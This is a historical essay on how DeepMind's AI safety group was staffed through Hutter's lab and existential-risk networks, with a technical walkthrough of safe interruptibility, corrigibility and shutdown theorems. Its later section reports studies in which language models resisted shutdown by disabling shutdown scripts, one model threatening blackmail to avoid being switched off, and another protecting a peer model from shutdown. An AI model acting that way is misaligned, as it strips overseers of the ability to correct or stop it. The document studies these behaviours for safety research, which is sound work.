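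Orseau also examined the usual assumption in reinforcement learning that an agent's mind lies outside the world it acts on. But a real program runs on a computer that someone can alter. He expected future AGIs to face an enormous number of hacking attempts, and he and Ring studied what happens when the environment can read and rewrite an agent's memory.

Although these are safety problems, MIRI introduced Orseau as a researcher whose goal was to build a practical theory of AGI, and he did not describe himself as trying to prevent extinction. He told his interviewer that no one could seriously hope to tackle AGI without appreciating AIXI. AIXI attracted people who wanted to build AGI as well as people who feared it, and Legg belonged to both groups.

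Orseau had contact with existential-risk circles. He was one of the experts who answered questions from Alexander Kruel, the LessWrong user who also questioned Legg in 2011. Kruel wanted to find out what academics thought about AI risk, so he wrote to noted experts, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and many computer science professors. Orseau's reply therefore doesn't show that he was a member of the forum, and his MIRI interview two years later is no stronger as evidence. By 2016 he was working with Armstrong on how to stop an agent from learning to resist interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) extended their result to ideal, uncomputable agents, so Orseau brought this style of theory with him to DeepMind.

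### Ortega and the recruits of 2017

Ortega had a different background. He had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and had belonged to a research group in Tübingen, Germany, that studied how people and machines learn to move and make decisions. He describes his main interests as bounded rationality, which is how to decide well with limited computing power, and adaptive control, which he treats as a problem of cause and effect. He later led a safety analysis team at DeepMind.

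Neither Ortega's biography nor Business Insider's report mentions a job, grant or fellowship from an existential-risk institute. He may still have had a connection, since people leave a lot out of professional biographies. His research did link him to the other recruits, because Leike and Orseau were building on it before all three were colleagues. Leike and colleagues credited the first use of Thompson sampling in their general setting to a 2010 paper, almost certainly one by Ortega and Daniel Braun.

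Less is known about the next few people. Miljan Martic co-wrote a 2017 paper with Leike and Legg on training agents from human preferences, a joint project with OpenAI. How he came to DeepMind is unclear.

Tom Everitt was a doctoral student of Hutter's in Canberra. In mid-2016 MIRI (2016) reported that Hutter's group had published a paper based on results from a MIRIx workshop, one of the local workshops MIRI supported. Everitt was the paper's lead author. In 2017 he wrote papers with DeepMind's safety researchers while still working on his doctorate, so he was a borderline member of their group at the end of that year.

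John Aslanides also came from Canberra, where Leike and Hutter supervised his master's thesis on reinforcement learning. Before that he had studied physics, worked on signal processing for the gravitational-wave project LIGO, and worked on a social network for open letters of gratitude. Aslanides gives 2017 as the year he joined DeepMind but doesn't name his team, so he may not have started in safety.

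| Researcher | Previous post | Documented tie to existential-risk circles | Academic lineage | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laurent Orseau | Associate professor, AgroParisTech, Paris (in 2013) | None before DeepMind; contact through interviews | Doctorate in 2007; co-author of Hutter | MIRI; LessWrong |
| Victoria Krakovna | Doctoral student, Harvard | Co-founder of FLI; rationality community | Statistics, Harvard | Future of Life Institute; Business Insider |
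| Jan Leike | Postdoctoral researcher, FHI | Job at FHI, then research associate | Doctorate under Hutter | Wiblin and Harris; Future of Humanity Institute |
| Pedro Ortega | Unclear; earlier in a Tübingen research group | None in his biography | Machine learning, Cambridge | Ortega; Business Insider |
| Miljan Martic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Wiblin and Harris |
| Tom Everitt | Doctoral student, ANU | Contact through a MIRIx workshop | Doctoral student of Hutter | MIRI, for the workshop |
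| John Aslanides | Master's student, ANU | None in his biography | Master's under Leike and Hutter | Aslanides |

### Hutter's students and co-authors

Of the seven, only Krakovna and Leike had held positions in existential-risk circles before they joined. Four had studied or published with Hutter, and so had Legg, who led the group and spent much of his time hiring. Legg had been Hutter's doctoral student in Switzerland years before Leike, Everitt and Aslanides studied with Hutter in Australia. Hutter later became a senior researcher at DeepMind.

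Hutter's network overlapped with existential-risk circles. Legg's thesis had won a prize named after the Singularity Institute, Leike worked at FHI and wrote with MIRI's researchers, and Hutter's group took part in a workshop that MIRI supported. Leike's interest in safety seems to have led him to Hutter. But a link to Hutter doesn't show that a researcher was worried about extinction. Hutter's students were experts in the theory of reinforcement learning, DeepMind's main method, and Legg could judge their work better than almost anyone, so he would have had good reason to hire them even if he had never thought about extinction.

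### Belonging to a network and being hired through one

In the accounts above, people in the safety group describe where they worked and what they believed. This shows that they belonged to the network, but not that DeepMind hired them through it. Showing that would take evidence that a member of the network told them about the job, recommended them or introduced them to the founders, and nobody in the group describes anything like that in these accounts.

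The circumstantial evidence of recruitment through personal contacts is strongest for Leike and Aslanides. Leike had already written a paper with Orseau, a DeepMind employee, and while he was at FHI its researchers met regularly with DeepMind's, so he probably didn't need an advertisement to learn that the company was hiring. But he describes applying and being interviewed, and his paper with Orseau had just won the best student paper award at a respected conference. Aslanides joined within about a year of his supervisor, which suggests a referral, but any referral would have come through Hutter's network rather than an existential-risk institute.

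The field was also so small that DeepMind would have hired people who had worked at the institutes or written papers with their staff even if it had advertised widely and picked the most experienced applicants. A list of rejected candidates would help to separate the two explanations, but DeepMind has not published one. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the team wanted to hire more people with doctorates in machine learning, but that too few of them were excited about working on safety.

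## How did the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind work together?

In 2016 researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and DeepMind, which Google owned, met every week. They also held a monthly seminar on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London. FHI's review of the year describes one seminar at which Laurent Orseau of DeepMind gave an overview of his work on models of agents, and Owain Evans of FHI led a discussion of a recent safety paper from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's group.

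### What the two sides shared

Jan Leike kept an FHI affiliation after he moved to DeepMind, the only joint appointment reported in the institute's updates. He and Evans also co-wrote, with others, a 2016 workshop paper about agents that have to pay to see their rewards. According to the institute's *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)*, Stuart Armstrong was writing a paper with Leike on how machines could learn human values, and had other projects with DeepMind researchers. Toby Ord also continued to collaborate with the company on AI safety.

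It is unclear when the meetings began, as Timelines Wiki also notes. The institute wrote that it had "strengthened" the collaboration in 2016, which suggests it already existed in some form. A conference accepted Orseau and Armstrong's joint paper on 6 May 2016, so the two were working together by then.

It is also unclear when the seminars ended. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that the monthly seminars were still running in the first quarter of 2017. In the third quarter, Eric Drexler, an FHI researcher, was taking part in a seminar series with DeepMind and planned to present in the next quarter. The institute's update for that quarter doesn't mention the seminars, which may have stopped or become too routine to report.

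FHI wanted closer ties to the machine learning community, and the collaboration gave it regular contact with people who built learning agents. DeepMind gained colleagues who had worked on the control of advanced AI for years, and some flattering publicity. In the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), Armstrong said that DeepMind "remains at the cutting edge" of AI safety. This was generous, since the company's safety group barely existed in June 2016. There is no sign that DeepMind paid for the praise, as the institute's updates from 2016 and 2017 do not list it among the funders.

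### The robot that stays out of the rain

The partnership's best-known product is "Safely Interruptible Agents", which Orseau and Armstrong presented at a machine learning conference in June 2016. They ask what happens when the operator has to step in while the agent is still learning. They assume that the operator has written a correct reward function, although much of the worry about advanced AI concerns badly written ones.

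In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor boxes matter more. It rains half the time, and when it rains the operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the robot earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to walk out, outdoor work earns 0.5 points on average. That is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort boxes, even though the operator intervened only to keep it dry.

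In a warehouse, the bias affects only a few boxes, but a more capable robot might disable its off switch for the same reason. An agent can also become biased toward being interrupted, as in an example from the Future of Humanity Institute (2016). Engineers train a Mars rover on Earth, and whenever it goes out of bounds, they switch it off and return it to the start. A rover that learns to rely on this will have problems on Mars, where nobody can move it back. The aim is therefore an agent that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them.

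Armstrong warned that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data, an obvious fix, changes the robot's behaviour in unfortunate ways. If the operator stops the robot only when it is about to drop a box, deleting those trips leaves data in which the robot never drops anything, so it won't learn to hold boxes properly.

### The definition

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to interrupt the robot by taking over its choice of action. The learning algorithm then treats going indoors as the robot's own choice. It would treat an ordinary shutdown as part of the environment, like a locked door, and the robot would learn to adapt to it.

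The scheme uses these symbols, slightly simplified from the paper:

- h is the history so far, meaning everything the agent has done and observed.
- π(a | h) is the probability that the agent's own policy chooses action a after history h.
- σ(a | h) is the same probability under the interruption policy, for example "go back inside".
- I(h), between 0 and 1, is how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when the operator has pressed a button and 0 otherwise.
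- θₜ, between 0 and 1, is an upper limit on the probability of interruption at step t.

The interruptible agent then chooses action a with probability

θₜ × I(h) × σ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ × I(h)) × π(a | h).

Say the operator has pressed the button, so I(h) is 1, and θₜ is 0.9. The robot's own policy is to keep carrying boxes, and the interruption policy is to go inside. The robot goes inside with probability 0.9 and keeps carrying boxes with probability 0.1.

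θₜ is the chance that the button works when pressed, and it has to start below 1. If the button always worked and the operator pressed it every time the robot stepped outside, the robot would never learn what carrying a box is worth. In the proofs, θₜ therefore rises towards 1 during training. This is a drawback for safety, because the button is least reliable early in training, when the robot is worst at its job.

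Now let V(π, h) be the total reward the agent can expect after history h if it follows π and nobody ever interrupts it again. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. Let V*(h) be the same total for the best possible policy, and let hₜ be the agent's actual history up to step t, interruptions included. A policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and σ, there is some sequence θₜ rising to 1 for which

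V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

In a weaker version, only the average of this gap over time has to shrink to zero. In both versions, a robot should choose its actions as if its operator will never carry it indoors again, even if the operator has done so a thousand times.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new target. If the agent has just earned reward r and arrived in situation s′, the targets are:

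- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose the robot earns no points for stepping outside. Once outside, it can carry a box in for 1 point or come back empty-handed for 0, and it has already learned both values. Its current estimate for stepping outside is 0.8, each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, and the trip is short enough to ignore γ. It rains, and the override sends the robot back empty-handed.

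Q-learning looks at the best action available outside, which is still carrying a box, so its target is 1 and the estimate rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Sarsa looks at what the robot actually did, so its target is 0 and the estimate falls to 0.4. Sorting boxes is worth 0.6, so the Sarsa robot now prefers to stay in. Smaller updates would soften the effect of a single wet day, but not the long-run average:

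| | Q-learning | Sarsa | Safe-Sarsa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target after a dry trip | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target after a wet trip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Long-run value of going out | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Better than sorting at 0.6? | Yes | No | Yes |

Safe-Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version. When it updates, it ignores the action that the override forced on the robot and draws one from the robot's own policy instead. On a wet day, it therefore uses the action the robot would have chosen if left alone, which is nearly always to carry a box. The occasional random exceptions disappear as the robot explores less.

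The proof for Q-learning relies on an older result, which showed that Q-learning finds the correct values as long as it tries every action in every situation infinitely often and its updates shrink at a suitable rate. It doesn't matter who chooses the actions, so Orseau and Armstrong only had to show that the agent still explores enough despite the interruptions.

In one of their schedules, the chance that the robot explores at random on its nth visit to a situation is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the chance that the override fails. The chance that both happen is proportional to 1/n. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the robot tries every action infinitely often, even though the button becomes almost perfectly reliable.

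The theorem assumes a finite number of situations, each of which the robot can reach from any other, so it doesn't cover a robot that one day of rain would permanently disable. The result also holds only in the limit of indefinite training, so it doesn't bound how biased the robot may be after a week of training.

### An ideal agent that tolerates interruption

Orseau and Armstrong also addressed a fear they traced to Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. As a counterexample, they described an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in an enormous range of worlds and is still safely interruptible.

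Orseau and Armstrong used an agent designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter instead of AIXI, which may never explore enough to learn what is best. The agent goes through a fixed list of possible worlds, finds the first that fits everything it has seen, and acts optimally for that world. Occasionally it acts at random for a while, which can expose a wrong guess. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often and proved that the modified agent meets the weaker version of their definition.

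The theorem covers every world that a computer program could generate, provided that nothing in it happens by chance. Like AIXI, the agent could not run on any real computer. In the proof, the button's reliability, θₜ, is 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which reaches 90% after about 22,000 steps and 99% after more than 10⁴³. The paper left open whether the reliability could rise faster.

This is a weaker reply to Bostrom than it looks. The agent tolerates interruptions because it acts as if it won't be interrupted again, whereas Bostrom's agent expects the shutdown and plans accordingly. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an agent that maximises reward while taking interruptions into account is not safely interruptible in general.

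In their example γ is 0.5, so each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. The best route is worth 2 in total if nobody interrupts, but less than 1.75 if the override works at least half the time. Another route gives a reward of 0.9 per step, never triggers an interruption, and is worth 1.8 in total. An agent that takes the interruptions into account picks the second route, for the same reason that the Sarsa robot stays indoors.

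### Utility indifference and corrigibility

Before he wrote with anyone at DeepMind, Armstrong had proposed an approach to this problem called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for any reward it loses when interrupted. In the warehouse, the robot would get 1 point whenever the operator carried it indoors, so rain would make no difference to its score. According to Orseau and Armstrong, this removes the bias from a single interruption. Their own method changes the agent's behaviour rather than its rewards, and covers repeated interruptions.

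In the 2015 paper "Corrigibility", Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI worked with Armstrong to develop utility indifference, which they used to make agents indifferent to a future change in the agents' goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) lists their four requirements for a corrigible agent. It should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

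Indifference falls well short of corrigibility, because an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to fix the button when it breaks. MIRI therefore described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility. Interruptibility covers interventions in an agent's day-to-day behaviour rather than in its goals, which utility indifference covers.

The central question of "Safely Interruptible Agents" therefore came from existential-risk circles. Armstrong listed both FHI and MIRI as his affiliations on the paper. The proof about ideal agents builds on work by Hutter and Lattimore in Orseau's field, so neither side would probably have written this paper alone.

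### An agent that knows about the switch

The most serious objection is that the theorem is about learning from interruptions, while the greater danger is an agent that understands its off switch. Q-learning has only a table of situations and actions, which doesn't represent the switch, and the override has no lasting effect on that table. An agent with a detailed model of the world could learn about the switch from its own code, or from reading the paper, even if no one had ever interrupted it.

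In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about such agents, which Thorstad explains. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. Thornley showed that, under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press. For example, suppose staying on is worth 1 to the agent and being off is worth 0. If the chance of a press is 50% when the agent leaves the button alone and 10% when it interferes, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 and interfering is worth 0.9.

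One of his assumptions is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Thorstad notes that one could naturally respond by denying this. He also argues that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that some of these could outweigh staying on. That is true, but somebody has to give the agent the right goals, which is the alignment problem.

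*Enter the Matrix* (2017) raises the more practical objection that the method works only if engineers relax a parameter slowly enough. The paper proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it keeps collecting reward and doesn't notice the interruption. This removes the incentive to resist as long as the deception works, but a more capable agent is more likely to see through it.

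Orseau and Armstrong acknowledged that they did not know whether every algorithm could be made safely interruptible. They gave policy search as a doubtful case. Policy search adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values, and methods of that kind later became a standard way to train language models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which includes a test of interruptibility, adds that the result for Q-learning depends on overriding the agent's action rather than forcing the agent to stay where it is.

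They also set aside scheduled interruptions, such as switching the agent off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. They thought these might need a completely different solution, because the agent should know about them in advance so that it can put down whatever it is carrying. Other researchers soon extended the definition to several agents that learn at the same time, in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

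### The big red button

The paper reached a much larger audience than most work on the convergence of Q-learning. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (2016), over 100 media articles mentioned it, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg pinned tweets about it. The outlets included BBC News, Newsweek and Gizmodo. MIRI described the coverage as "often hyperbolic" in a newsletter republished by the Future of Life Institute (2016).

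Much of the press coverage presented the research as a big red button for turning off a rogue AI. The paper encouraged this by using the phrase "big red button" in its abstract. However, it assumes that the operator already has a button that can override the agent, and examines how to keep the agent from learning the wrong lesson when somebody presses it. The theorem offers no protection against the kind of rogue AI that worried newspaper readers, one that knows about the button and opposes its use.

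The attention was still useful to both organisations. Few machine learning researchers in 2016 had thought about whether an agent might learn to resist its operator. The paper gave them a version of the question they could work on with standard algorithms, which was probably a bigger contribution than the theorem.

### Do language models accept shutdown?

Researchers can now use language models to test the case that the theorem leaves out. These models can learn what a shutdown is from text, without ever being interrupted, and researchers can tell them in a message that one is coming.

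Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive assessment so far. They gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would trigger a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for instance by disabling the script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

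An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. With wording that gave the instruction priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

DeepMind's interpretability team investigated the cause in 2025. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda built a similar test and read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked. They counted a run as a failure if the model did anything other than immediately run the command, even if it only looked around the file system. By that standard, the model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with no advance instruction, and in 84% when they told it beforehand to allow a shutdown. In its reasoning, the model often treated the warning as a trick or as the real puzzle. When they then told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction and that it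 should keep running the command, it complied every time.

Thorstad reports that the clearer instructions eliminated resistance in all three models the team tested, even when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. They did not test Grok 4, the model that had most often ignored clearer instructions.

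Their explanation is convincing, but it weakens Bostrom's argument less than it might seem, because the argument never depended on a survival drive. A model that disables a script to finish its maths is behaving like his paperclip maker on a tiny scale. Fortunately, a sentence or two of instructions stopped it, though this helps less when developers can't foresee the conflict.

Thorstad is more sceptical. He points out that nothing harmful was at stake in the maths test, that it was a single study of a single task, and that the stubborn resistance came mostly from one of the 13 models. These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from it, but there is other evidence of resistance. In an Anthropic experiment that he also describes, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless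 the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

How much of this depends on the prompt is still in dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that when a Google DeepMind team removed language stressing the importance of the model's goals from such tests, scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. The team added that businesses almost never use such language in their own prompts.

The same article described experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz on whether models would protect other models from shutdown. The researchers said their prompts contained no such language either, yet Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a good working history with. They told Fortune (2026) that the models might be copying how humans protect others, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Safe interruptibility doesn't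 cover this behaviour, because it concerns only what an agent learns from its own interruptions.

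## How did the group grow through Oxford and Cambridge networks after 2017?

In January 2019, about two years after DeepMind's first safety researchers had started work, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) returned to Puerto Rico for a conference called Beneficial AGI. FLI's booklet *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) has a short biography of each participant and records who had joined those researchers by then. It includes 14 DeepMind employees, as well as several people who moved to the company later.

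### Four out of four

Four of the 14 describe their own work as AI safety. Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike had been there since 2016, while Ramana Kumar, a research scientist, and Richard Ngo, a research engineer, were new. All four report a position at an existential-risk institute. Krakovna had kept her role at FLI and Leike his at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Ngo had also worked at FHI, and Kumar was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

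Four out of four is less impressive than it sounds, because the booklet covers only people invited to a safety conference that one of these institutes ran. It leaves out Laurent Orseau and Pedro Ortega, who had no known post at such an institute before DeepMind. Including them would make the proportion four in six. A broader definition of safety would also add Jonathan Uesato, an engineer who wanted to keep machine learning systems from performing too poorly, even in the worst case. He came from Microsoft Research and a self-driving car company, and he mentions no institute.

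The participants also had a reason to mention their ties, because time at FHI would have impressed this audience more than most. The biographies are therefore good evidence that someone held a particular job, but poor evidence of how common such jobs were in the group.

### A degree and a student group

Three other DeepMind researchers in the booklet, Iason Gabriel, Irina Higgins and Neil Rabinowitz, had doctorates from Oxford. Gabriel had studied politics there and worked for the United Nations in Lebanon and Sudan. None of them mentions effective altruism or an existential-risk institute. DeepMind was based in London and hired many researchers with doctorates, so it would have employed a lot of Oxford and Cambridge graduates regardless of its views on existential risk.

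Ngo is the clearest case of someone who came through a student network, because he has described it himself. He writes in his essay *Lessons from my time in effective altruism* that he first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong and got involved around the end of 2014, when he arrived at Oxford to study computer science and philosophy. He went to several of the movement's conferences and made friends with people who organised its student groups. He eventually settled on a career in AI safety and took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge in 2017–18. He then interned at FHI and spent two years as an engineer on DeepMind's safety team. He was already at DeepMind in January 2019, so the internship can have lasted only a few months.

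Like Krakovna, Ngo worried about AI first and got his technical training afterwards. He calls his route into the field relatively easy and credits this partly to luck, including having smart and altruistic friends. He doesn't say that any of them told him about the job or recommended him for it.

Elizabeth Barnes also came from a student society. While studying computer science at Cambridge, she founded Future of Sentience, which focused on improving the long-run future, according to *Beth Barnes*, a profile from CSER, the Cambridge existential-risk centre. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. By January 2019 she was research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist. She and Legg worked on scaling laws, according to *Beth Barnes*, a profile from METR, the AI testing organisation she later founded. These are formulas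 for predicting how much better a deep learning system gets as it grows, a subject close to Legg's old interest in when AGI would arrive.

Her involvement in the society shows that she was working on the long-run future before she worked for Legg. CSER doesn't call the society an effective altruism group, so her involvement isn't grounds for counting her as an effective altruist.

Other recruits had ties to the same circles but had not studied at either university. Rohin Shah was a fifth-year doctoral student at Berkeley in January 2019, and wrote in his biography that he had been involved with effective altruism for several years. He summarised new research every week in his Alignment Newsletter, so by the time he joined DeepMind he had probably read more of the field's research than almost anyone in it. János Kramár, a DeepMind engineer who analysed systems of several interacting agents,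 had a master's degree in statistics from Harvard and had worked in algorithmic trading. He had also co-written a survey of research priorities for FLI's first Puerto Rico conference in 2015.

### Kumar's grant

Ramana Kumar had two Cambridge degrees, but the booklet mentions no student group. His documented ties are to MIRI and FLI. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) records that FLI recommended him for a $36,750 grant while he was a doctoral student, and that he went to two workshops in spring 2016, one hosted by MIRI.

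He specialised in formal verification, which Leike had also worked on as a master's student. His dissertation won an award for work on programming languages, and he was a lead developer of CakeML, a language with machine-checked proofs that its programs run correctly. The grant paid for him to apply these skills to a problem about AI systems that improve themselves.

Suppose an agent is about to replace itself with a better version, which Kumar calls its child. The child will take an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, so the parent needs to know that it can trust the child's proofs. An inconsistent proof system can prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe, so the parent must at least show that the child's system is consistent. This is impossible if the child reasons in the same system as the parent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent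 system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

Kumar's team tried a proposed way around this called model polymorphism, in which the agent proves that an action is safe for a number of further steps that the proof leaves unspecified, rather than for all time. They worked in Botworld, a simulated world of robots, with software that checks every step of a proof. Kumar called the theorem they were after a massive undertaking in an interview with Creighton (2019) for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. They built much of what a proof would need and learned what else it would take, but apparently didn't finish it.

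Kumar was already an expert in verification before the grant, which paid him to work on a problem that mattered to MIRI before he took a safety job at DeepMind. His biography includes no mention of machine learning, which makes him an exception among the new recruits.

### Internships in Oxford and Montreal

FHI was well placed to give people a first job in safety. Sandberg writes that at its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. In 2018 it began offering two-year posts to young researchers through its Research Scholars Programme, and scholarships to doctoral students at Oxford. Interns with no record in the field could work on a research problem under supervision, which gave later employers some work to judge them by.

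Zachary Kenton, for example, spent time at both universities before DeepMind hired him. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and took a doctorate in string theory and cosmology at Queen Mary University of London in 2017. By January 2019 he had worked as a data scientist, visited MILA, Yoshua Bengio's machine learning institute in Montreal, and been a research assistant at FHI under Owain Evans. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in an Oxford machine learning group, working on how reinforcement learning agents can explore safely.

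Kramár and David Krueger also spent time at MILA. Kramár interned there in 2016 and helped develop Zoneout, which improves the training of some neural networks by randomly freezing parts of their memory. Krueger was a doctoral student there. He went into deep learning in 2013 hoping to steer it in a good direction and to learn why fears of extinction were misguided, but he concluded that they weren't. He interned at FHI in 2016 and at DeepMind in 2018. He didn't stay at DeepMind, and later became an assistant professor at Cambridge. His page at Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning lab lists reducing the risk of human extinction from AI as a broad aim of his research.

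There is less evidence about Vladimir Mikulik and Sebastian Farquhar, who both later worked at DeepMind, and it is unclear how DeepMind came to hire either of them. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows Mikulik and Leike at a discussion of AI safety at FHI on 20 January 2018, when Leike was already at DeepMind. The two had therefore met, but this doesn't establish that the meeting led to a job. Farquhar was the first author of a 2017 report on existential risk and diplomacy for the Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

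| Researcher | Oxford or Cambridge | Documented tie to existential-risk circles | At DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramana Kumar | Cambridge, master's and doctorate | MIRI research associate; FLI grant | Research scientist by January 2019 |
| Richard Ngo | Oxford degree; Cambridge master's | Effective altruism; FHI internship | Research engineer by January 2019 |
| Elizabeth Barnes | Cambridge, computer science | Founded a student society on the long-run future | Assistant to the chief scientist by January 2019 |
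| János Kramár | None listed | Survey for FLI's 2015 conference | Research engineer by January 2019 |
| David Krueger | None before DeepMind | FHI internship, 2016 | Intern, 2018 |
| Zachary Kenton | Cambridge degree; Oxford postdoctoral post | FHI research assistant | Joined after January 2019 |
| Rohin Shah | None listed | Effective altruism | Joined after January 2019 |
| Vladimir Mikulik | Unclear | Took part in a discussion at FHI | Joined later |
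| Sebastian Farquhar | Unclear | Report for the Global Priorities Project | Joined later |

Only Ngo and Shah say they were involved in effective altruism, and only Ngo describes being involved at Oxford or Cambridge. A job, internship or grant from an institute is a more common link than a student group. After the 2020 hiring freeze, FHI could no longer take on new people this way.

Allan Dafoe followed a similar path. He joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program, and later moved to DeepMind to work on AI governance.

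### Advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours is a careers advice organisation in the effective altruism movement. On its podcast in March 2018, Wiblin and Harris spent half of their interview with Leike on how listeners could get a job like his. Wiblin opened the episode with an advertisement for Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference, and closed it by inviting Leike to inspire people to join him. Leike said DeepMind was trying hard to hire for safety work but finding it difficult, and that anyone really good at machine learning should come and work there.

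Leike said the best first degree was computer science and mathematics, and that students should take the harder courses. They should try to publish at least one paper before applying for a doctorate, and choose a supervisor who had time for them over a famous one. Research scientists usually needed a doctorate, which took three or four years in Europe, after a master's degree, or five or six in the United States. But Leike said the skills mattered more than the certificate, and he mentioned people whom industry laboratories had hired halfway through their doctorates. Research engineers didn't strictly need a doctorate, but they had to be very good at coding and understand machine learning.

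Leike suggested that someone with a doctorate in physics read up on machine learning, find an internship and publish a paper. Kenton's path from string theory was much like this, and Leike even named MILA as a good place for an internship. To meet people in the field, he recommended the big machine learning conferences, without mentioning Effective Altruism Global, and advised reading the papers beforehand to ask better questions than everyone else.

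Leike also thought many people rushed into safety research before they had the skills. Those who tried to do it independently early on tended not to succeed. Some worried that ordinary machine learning research would make AI more dangerous by making it more capable, but he thought this concern was exaggerated. That view suited his employer, which was trying to build AGI. But he was probably right about the skills, and he had trained for a long time himself.

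People in effective altruism often said that AI safety had a "talent gap", and Leike told listeners that it was much larger than the funding gap. This was easy to misunderstand, because the team was short of people who both had a doctorate and were concerned about AI safety. Ngo, who was concerned but had no doctorate, writes that after reading about the gap he expected to get into the field very easily, and was disillusioned when people advised him to get a doctorate first.

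None of the researchers in the table says that the episode brought them to DeepMind, so the number of people it recruited is unknown. The episode certainly described what the company wanted to an audience that already took the risk seriously.

### The three teams of 2019

By December 2019 Leike led a team. He told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that DeepMind's technical AGI safety group consisted of roughly three teams. The incentive theory team modelled what an agent would have reason to do in different situations, such as the cleaning robot's reason to empty its own bin. The agent analysis team tried to find out how DeepMind's best existing agents made decisions by watching what they did and looking inside their neural networks. Leike's agent alignment team worked on reward modelling, in which a system learns its reward function from human judgements.

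He called this a portfolio because nobody knew which approach would work. DeepMind had separate teams for ethics research and policy, and people elsewhere in the company worked on related problems such as fairness and resistance to misleading inputs.

The podcast was another recruitment channel. The host thanked Ngo and Vishal Maini for helping with the questions. Both had worked at DeepMind at the start of the year, and Maini's job there included recruiting. At the end of the interview, Leike described the vacancies. He wanted engineers to have a master's degree in machine learning or practical experience building and training deep learning systems, and scientists to have a doctorate in machine learning or something equivalent. People early in their doctorates could apply for internships.

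He also said openly that the safety community produced too many vague blog posts, which were difficult to criticise or build on, and that its habit of thinking from first principles could lead people to reinvent what was already in the literature. He wanted its members to write technical papers in the language of machine learning. An applicant who had only read and argued about AI risk online would therefore have struggled to convince him.

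### Job notices on the Effective Altruism Forum

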